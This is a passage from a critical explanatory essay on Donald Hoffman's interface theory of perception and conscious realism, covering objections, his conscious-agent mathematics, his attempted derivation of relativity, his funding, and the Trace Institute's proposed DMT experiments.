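A bigger gap separates the theorem from the interface theory. Fitness-only uses no less information about the world than Truth does. Choosing correctly with it requires the information that the second smell means a one-in-five chance of the best food. The strategies differ in how they use this information, and the theorem shows that it's better to weigh all the possibilities than to bet on the most likely one. Hoffman and his coauthors explained that they gave both strategies the same framework so that they could compete, and that they believe real perceptual inference takes place in a space that need not resemble the world. That belief may be right, but the theorem doesn't establish it. In the handbook chapter, Hoffman nevertheless presented the theorem as showing that space, time and shape are the wrong language for describing reality, although none of them appears in it.

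### Objections and replies

In 2015, Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, used Hoffman's own evidence against him in *Did Humans Evolve to See Things as They Really Are?*, published in Scientific American. Some harmless snakes look like venomous ones because predators avoid the venomous ones. Shermer argued that mimicry works only if there is an objective reality to mimic. Hoffman's handbook chapter answers a similar objection. He agrees that something exists whether or not anyone looks, but says it isn't a snake and doesn't resemble one. People agree that they see a snake because they belong to the same species and construct similar icons, just as they all see depth in the flat drawing of a Necker cube.

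This answers Shermer's objection as he phrased it, because the theory doesn't deny that an external world exists. For the same reason, the theory isn't solipsism, though John Hummel saw it that way in the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* But mimicry supports Hoffman less than he suggested in 2008. A harmless snake benefits from its coloured bands only if bands go with venom often enough to make predators wary. The predator's perception therefore tracks a real regularity, whatever snakes and venom ultimately are.

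Shermer also asked how anyone could land a spacecraft on Mars if perception weren't getting closer to the truth. Hoffman replies with another of his group's results, the Invention of Symmetry theorem. According to the theorem, creatures could perceive three-dimensional space and act in it with perfect predictability whatever the structure of the real world, provided that the world has enough states. Successful action therefore doesn't prove that perception resembles reality, though the theorem gives no reason to think a resemblance is unlikely.

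The philosopher Jonathan Cohen questioned what "veridical" means here. One of his criticisms, as Hoffman listed them in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), was that the interface theory actually argues for veridical perception of payoffs. In the small example, the organism that sees "good" and "bad" is never wrong about which sites are good for it. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash had replied in 2015 that payoffs are not features of an independent world, because they would disappear if the organism did. Their reply is reasonable given their definition of veridical perception, but whether a site holds between 25 and 75 units doesn't depend on any organism, and "good" indicates that too.

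Hoffman's group also argues that payoffs rarely track the world. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (2020), Prakash, Fields and colleagues asked whether the structures in our experience also exist in the world. They proved that as the number of states grows, the probability that a payoff function preserves a structure such as order approaches zero. However, their proof treats all possible payoff functions as equally likely. Ten quantities of a resource can be matched with ten different payoffs in 3,628,800 ways, and in only two do the payoffs rise or fall steadily. But only 512, including those two, have a single peak, or about one in 7,000. Hoffman's group considers single-peaked payoffs common in nature because animals need moderate amounts of water, salt and oxygen. The biological case for this is good, but it implies that nature doesn't pick payoff functions at random, so we can learn little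 about real animals from the near-zero probability.

Real animals also have many tasks. Hoffman and Singh (2012) guessed that serving more tasks wouldn't make perception more truthful, but left the question open until someone had modelled it. In 2022, Berke and colleagues simulated organisms that had to use one fixed perceptual system for several tasks, and the fittest were those that perceived the world accurately. Dalla Riva then proved, in *Between Interface and Truth*, that with a fixed system, selection favours keeping exactly the distinctions the tasks require, as far as the system's capacity allows.

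The small example shows why if we add a second task that pays 1 above 50 units and nothing below. The organism that sees "good" and "bad" still averages 0.75 on the first task but only 0.5 on the second. The organism that sees "below 50" and "above 50" averages 0.5 on the first and 0.75 on the second. An organism with four colours, one for each quarter of the scale, averages 0.75 on both. The Fitness-Beats-Truth manuscript considers payoffs that change over time and argues that Fitness-only keeps its advantage at every moment. But Fitness-only can recalculate its averages only if its percepts still distinguish the states that now matter.

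Hoffman can accept much of this. The labels in Dalla Riva's theorem are arbitrary, so any four colours will do, in any order, and none has to look like a quantity. The result supports the claim that perception distinguishes things that really differ, which is weaker than the claim that it resembles them. But it counts against the idea that selection generally leaves perception without information about the world's structure.

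Barton Anderson, one of the 2015 commentators, made a related point about regulating the body. An animal that can tell only that its salt level is bad doesn't know whether to eat more salt or less. Hoffman and his co-authors replied that it can try something and see whether its payoff improves, as in reinforcement learning. That would work, but an animal that could sense whether its salt was too high or too low wouldn't need to experiment, and a wrong first try can be fatal.

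The last objection is that the argument refutes itself. Evolutionary theory rests on observations of fossils, animals and DNA, but Hoffman uses it to conclude that DNA doesn't exist when nobody perceives it. Allan (2022), in *Hoffman's Conscious Realism*, lists self-refutation among the theory's most serious problems. Hoffman replies that he needs only the abstract core of Darwinism (variation, selection and retention), which applies to songs and ideas as well as animals and assumes nothing about physical objects. He compares the rest of evolutionary theory to a ladder that one can kick away after climbing it.

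The mathematics still holds without physical objects, but only as a set of conditional statements. To apply it to people, Hoffman has to claim that selection shaped human perception, and the evidence for that came through human senses. He could instead argue by contradiction that his opponents can't believe both that people evolved and that perception is veridical. The published abstract of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* comes close to this, since it starts from the assumption that perception infers states of an objective world. If this argument worked, his opponents would have to give up one of the two beliefs, but it wouldn't establish which one.

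## How did he become a consciousness theorist and public speaker, and how has the theory fared?

Hoffman's interest in consciousness is almost as old as his vision research at Irvine. His CV lists talks on "observer theory" from 1986, including one at a conference for Office of Naval Research contractors. He developed the idea with Bennett and Prakash into a technical book, *Observer Mechanics* (1989), which offers a theory of consciousness and its relationship to physics, according to the Pari Center's speaker biography, *Donald Hoffman*. In 1997, a year before *Visual Intelligence* came out, he gave a conference talk called "Does the Brain Create Consciousness, Or Vice Versa?"

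By 2005 he had chosen an answer, and he titled his contribution to the collection *What We Believe but Cannot Prove* "Consciousness is fundamental". He published the full position in 2008, in "Conscious realism and the mind-body problem". Conscious realism is the claim that the objective world consists of conscious agents and their experiences. He held this view before he ran the evolutionary simulations of 2010 or proved the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem, so neither can have led him to it.

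Conscious realism is a form of idealism, the old philosophical view that reality is mental. It differs from the kind of panpsychism in which every electron has a little consciousness. Hoffman told Nautilus that an electron is part of the interface and disappears when the interface does.

### Why would the hidden world be conscious?

The interface theory doesn't imply conscious realism. If perception hides reality, the hidden part could be anything. A computer desktop, for example, hides circuits that presumably experience nothing. Hoffman gave further arguments for conscious realism in a 2014 book chapter, *Consciousness and the Interface Theory of Perception*.

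Neurons are physical objects, so under the interface theory they are icons, and Hoffman thinks icons can't produce experience. He accepts that brain activity goes along with experience. But in *Consciousness And Its Spacetime Headset*, an essay written for the Berggruen Prize, Hoffman (2025) pointed out that crowds gather before trains arrive without causing them to arrive. This comparison leaves out experiments in which someone intervenes. Injecting an anaesthetic takes away experience, whereas assembling a crowd doesn't bring a train. Hoffman could answer that dragging an icon to the trash also has real effects, through circuits the user never sees. In that case, something behind the neurons affects experience, and the interface theory leaves open whether it is conscious.

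He also appeals to physics. Quantum theory and general relativity together suggest that the concept of spacetime breaks down at about 10⁻³⁵ metres, and some physicists are looking for something more basic. Hoffman infers that objects in spacetime, including brains, aren't fundamental and that nobody has justified attributing causal powers to them. But temperature isn't fundamental either, and raising it can still make water boil, so something can have causal powers without being fundamental.

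The chapter's other main argument is the scrambling theorem, which Hoffman published in 2006 as a reply to people who think an experience is identical to some function of the brain. Suppose Jack and Jill both say "red" when they see a tomato and "green" when they see a lime, but Jill has the experience with tomatoes that Jack has with limes. They behave identically, but their experiences differ. The theorem extends this to any number of experiences and any possible experiment. Hoffman concluded that experience can't be identical to function, and that integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a measure of how much information a system generates as a whole, is false.

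The proof starts from a set of experiences and a separate set of functions, then shows that shuffling the experiences can leave the functions unchanged. Someone who thinks that seeing red simply is a certain function won't accept that there are two sets. The theorem shows at most that this identity, unlike that of a dozen and twelve, isn't true by definition. Many scientific identities aren't true by definition either. For example, chemists had to discover that water is H₂O.

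Finally, Hoffman says that no physical theory has explained even one specific experience, such as the taste of mint. This is a reason to try something else, and the chapter presents conscious realism as an attempt, made "knowing full well we are likely to be wrong". His own theory doesn't explain the taste of mint either. *Linda G. O'Bryant Proposal* (Hoffman, Prakash and Chattopadhyay, 2023) starts by assuming that experiences such as the taste of chocolate exist. Hoffman replies that every theory has assumptions it can't explain. That is fair, but it means that his theory has to justify itself by explaining the physical world.

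It also has to rely on mathematics, which raises a problem that the chapter acknowledges. If evolution gave people unreliable senses, it may have given them unreliable logic too. Hoffman wrote that this would be a "showstopper", but that he expects selection to favour sound reasoning even where it doesn't favour true perception. He called the question open.

He has also written briefly about machines. His CV lists an encyclopedia entry, "Computer consciousness" (2009), and an essay for a collection on thinking machines, "Evolving AI" (2015). The *Whitepaper* of the Trace Institute, which he now leads, calls it futile to look for a ghost in the machine, because machines are themselves only representations within consciousness. On this view, neither a computer nor a brain can create consciousness, so the argument gives no reason to treat the two differently. In *Categorical AI phenomenology*,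 his collaborator Prentner (2026) proposed asking instead how far a computer shares the relational structure of experience.

### A conscious agent with two experiences

Hoffman and Prakash set out their mathematical model in *Objects of consciousness* (2014). They tried to assume very little. They thought the model needed probabilities for experiences, decisions and effects on the world, but they did not require agents to maximise anything or to have a model of themselves.

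A conscious agent has a set of possible experiences, X, and a set of possible actions, G. Three tables of probabilities, called Markovian kernels, connect these to a world, W. The perception table, P, gives the probability of each experience for each state of the world. The decision table, D, gives the probability of each action for each experience, and the action table, A, gives the probability of each new state of the world for each action. The agent also has a counter, *n*, that records how many times the kernels have run.

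Suppose an agent can experience red or green and can push or pull, and that its world has two states, *a* and *b*. Let the tables be

decide: after red, push 0.9 and pull 0.1; after green, push 0.2 and pull 0.8

act: push always leads to *a*; pull leads to *a* or *b*, with probability 0.5 each

perceive: *a* gives red 0.8 and green 0.2; *b* gives red 0.2 and green 0.8

A push is followed by red with probability 0.8, and a pull is followed by red with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. An agent that experiences red therefore experiences red next with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. After green, the probability is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56. Under conscious realism, the world is a network of other agents, so *a* and *b* are states of that network, and what one agent does changes what others experience.

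Nothing in these numbers is specific to consciousness. The same tables could describe a vending machine with a sensor and a lever. *Objects of consciousness* proposes that some agent or network of agents can represent every property of consciousness. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that everything that fits the model is conscious.

*Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism* makes the related objection that Hoffman uses "conscious agent" both for a mind, which perceives and decides, and for a mathematical object, which contains sets. It quotes his acknowledgement that the model "is not, and cannot create, consciousness". Hoffman doesn't always distinguish the two. In the 2025 essay he notes that all the agents in his latest theory share one infinite set of possible states. He calls this set the "Source" of experience and then tells the reader, "Your neighbor is yourself." But the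 shared set is part of the mathematical description, and using the same set to describe two people doesn't make them one person.

### Combining agents, and hiding part of the world

If complex minds are made of simpler agents, Hoffman has to explain how minds combine. The psychologist William James thought they couldn't. He imagined twelve men who each think of one word of a sentence, and pointed out that nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. In the 2014 chapter, Hoffman answered with an example from his vision research. One agent turns a series of still dots into smooth motion, and a second uses that motion to create a solid shape. The example shows how one agent could use another's output, but it doesn't explain how two agents could combine into a single agent.

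*Fusions of Consciousness*, which Hoffman and colleagues published in 2023, develops mathematics for combining agents and fusing them into a new one. It also proposes a link to physics through decorated permutations, which classify certain interactions between particles and, according to Hoffman, also classify patterns in the dynamics of agents. In the more recent work, a single kernel replaces perceiving, deciding and acting. The agent above becomes a table with the rows (0.77, 0.23) and (0.56, 0.44).

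*Traces of Consciousness* (2024), by Hoffman, Prakash and Chattopadhyay, adds an account of what happens when an observer misses some of the states. Hoffman's example is a faulty traffic light:

| Now | Next red | Next green | Next yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Yellow | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

For an observer who can't see green, the spells of green are hidden; 80 per cent of them end in red and the rest in yellow. For this observer, the probability that red follows red is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.44, and the probability that yellow follows red is 0.56. After yellow, the probabilities are 0.54 for red and 0.46 for yellow. This smaller table is the trace of the larger one. In both, the light spends 0.964 times as long on red as on yellow in the long run.

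One agent ranks below another if its table is a trace of the other's. This order is partial, because two agents can exist without either being a trace of the other. Hoffman and his co-authors proved that the order is compatible with a logic of probabilistic belief from their earlier work on observers, which connects the new theory to the 1989 book. They also use the order to answer James. Two agents can combine if they have a "join", roughly the smallest agent of which both are traces, and many pairs have none. This condition specifies exactly when two tables fit into a larger one, but it doesn't explain why there would be a new subject who is conscious of the whole sentence, which is what James wanted to know.

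Infinitely many larger tables can also produce the same trace. Hoffman studied the same kind of inverse problem as a student, but he has not yet found a constraint, like rigidity, that would narrow down the possibilities for this one.

### Can it produce physics?

Hoffman says that any theory that makes consciousness fundamental, including his own, must derive the known laws of physics from it, and that so far none has. Prakash did show that some functions describing the long-run behaviour of the theory's agents have the same form as the quantum wave functions of free particles. But functions of that form appear in the mathematics of anything that repeats in a cycle, so the match is weak evidence for the theory.

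The essay's account of special relativity is specific enough to check. In its example, a long cycle of states always comes in the same order, and each observer sees only some of them. Each observer has a counter that advances only at the states that observer sees. If Fran sees states 1 to 4 and Sid sees states 2 to 5, Fran sees Sid's counter advance three times for every four advances of her own, and Sid sees the same of hers. Hoffman proposes that clock time is the square root of counter time, so each sees the other's clock run at √(3/4), or about 0.87, times the normal rate. Relativity gives the same figure for two people moving apart at half the speed of light, and the slowing is mutual there too.

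But the rule fails with a third observer. If Tom sees states 3 to 6, he shares three of his four states with Sid, so he also moves at half the speed of light relative to Sid. Under relativity, if Tom is going the same way, he moves at 0.8 times the speed of light relative to Fran, and she should see his clock run at 0.6 of the normal rate. But Fran and Tom share two of four states, so Hoffman's rule gives √(2/4), or about 0.71. Choosing different states can't bring this down to 0.6, because two observers who each see three of Sid's four states must have at least two in common. Longer cycles don't help either, since the same limit applies to the fractions. Hoffman's rule can match any pair of observers, but not three moving along a line in this way. A more complicated rule might succeed.

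Hoffman doesn't claim to have finished the derivation. The essay ends with eight unproved conjectures, and the first is that longer and longer cycles converge to the spacetime of special relativity. The others concern:

- gravity
- the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of quantum measurements
- the Big Bang and the expansion of the universe
- the elementary particles
- the probabilities of particle collisions
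- the breakdown of spacetime at tiny distances
- quantum entanglement

He told Nautilus that these are "technical theorems that we must prove, or we're wrong", and that he expects publishable answers within a year or two.

Proving all eight conjectures would be a major achievement in mathematical physics, but it wouldn't confirm the theory's central claim that the states are experiences. The derivations would use only tables and counters, and would work just as well if the states weren't conscious. Prentner uses a similar formalism and wants it to be neutral about what reality is made of. Disproving the conjectures could still refute the theory in its present form.

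According to the white paper itself, the model also fits experience imperfectly. States in the model recur, whereas people never have exactly the same experience twice. People also feel time flow in one direction, while some Markov processes look the same forwards and backwards.

### Audiences and funders

For years Hoffman developed these ideas alongside more conventional work. In 2008 he spoke at the Naval Research Labs about using radar to detect periscopes. That same year he taught a five-day workshop called "Consciousness Is Fundamental" at the Esalen Institute, a retreat centre in Big Sur, California. The Chopra Foundation, founded by the alternative-medicine author Deepak Chopra, gave him its Rustum Roy Spirit Award in 2013. Chopra also edited the book that contains the 2014 chapter.

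Hoffman's main funder for consciousness research was the Faggin Foundation, set up by the microprocessor pioneer Federico Faggin and his wife. It gave $50,000 in 2014 to a project he led and $200,000 a year from 2015 to 2018 to projects he co-led, for a total of $850,000. The federal agencies that had paid for his vision research did not fund this work, and the last federal grant on his CV is from 2001.

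His public career grew quickly in the same period. He gave a series of interviews to the public television programme *Closer To Truth* in 2013 and a TED talk, "Do we see reality as it is?", in Vancouver in 2015. Over the next three years he gave dozens of podcast and radio interviews, and in 2017 he spoke at a symposium in Pisa that the Dalai Lama attended. W. W. Norton and Penguin's Allen Lane published *The Case Against Reality*, his book about the interface theory, in 2019. He then gave long interviews to podcasters such as Tim Ferriss. The Trace Institute's *Podcasts, explainers, and updates from the team* puts his total audience in the millions.

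Researchers have also taken some notice of the theory. Hoffman gave a plenary talk on conscious agents at the 2014 consciousness conference in Tucson, and *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a scoping review, covers the conscious agent thesis among other theories.

### The Trace Institute and the DMT proposal

Hoffman and Prakash announced the Trace Institute in June 2026. Research has already begun, according to its home page, *What is the true nature of reality?*, and the institute's *Build it with us* sets the formal opening for January 2027. The group is looking for funders before then. Its white paper is still a draft, with a blank abstract and missing citations. The home page states that "The math is published", which is true of the definition of an agent and the theorem about traces, but the institute's *A research program for the foundations of reality* describes the recovery of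 physics as conjectured.

The institute's first public project concerns DMT, a psychedelic drug whose users often report meeting intelligent beings. According to UC Irvine's *A new theory says DMT entities might be real* (2026), Hoffman wrote the preprint, *Traces of the Other*, with Andrew Gallimore and Niffe Hermansson. Gallimore, a neurobiologist who runs the nonprofit Noonautics, argues that the drug disrupts the usual interface and may let people perceive conscious agents they had no evolutionary reason to notice.

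The Debrief's *DMT Users Have Described Encounters with Non-Human Intelligences for Decades* describes two proposed tests, both using a steady DMT infusion that can prolong the experience for up to an hour. In one, a computer in a sealed room would show blue or yellow, and a volunteer would try to learn the colour from one of the beings. In the other, two isolated volunteers would try to pass a random word to each other through a being they both meet. The project's web page, the Trace Institute's *Traces of the Other*, describes the research in the future tense and gives no results.

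Present science couldn't explain a volunteer reliably naming the hidden colour. Such a result would be evidence that information had reached the volunteer by some unknown route, but telepathy would fit it as well as conscious realism does. Failure would be just as hard to interpret because, as the preprint acknowledges, the beings might not cooperate. Hallucination remains the preprint's default explanation.
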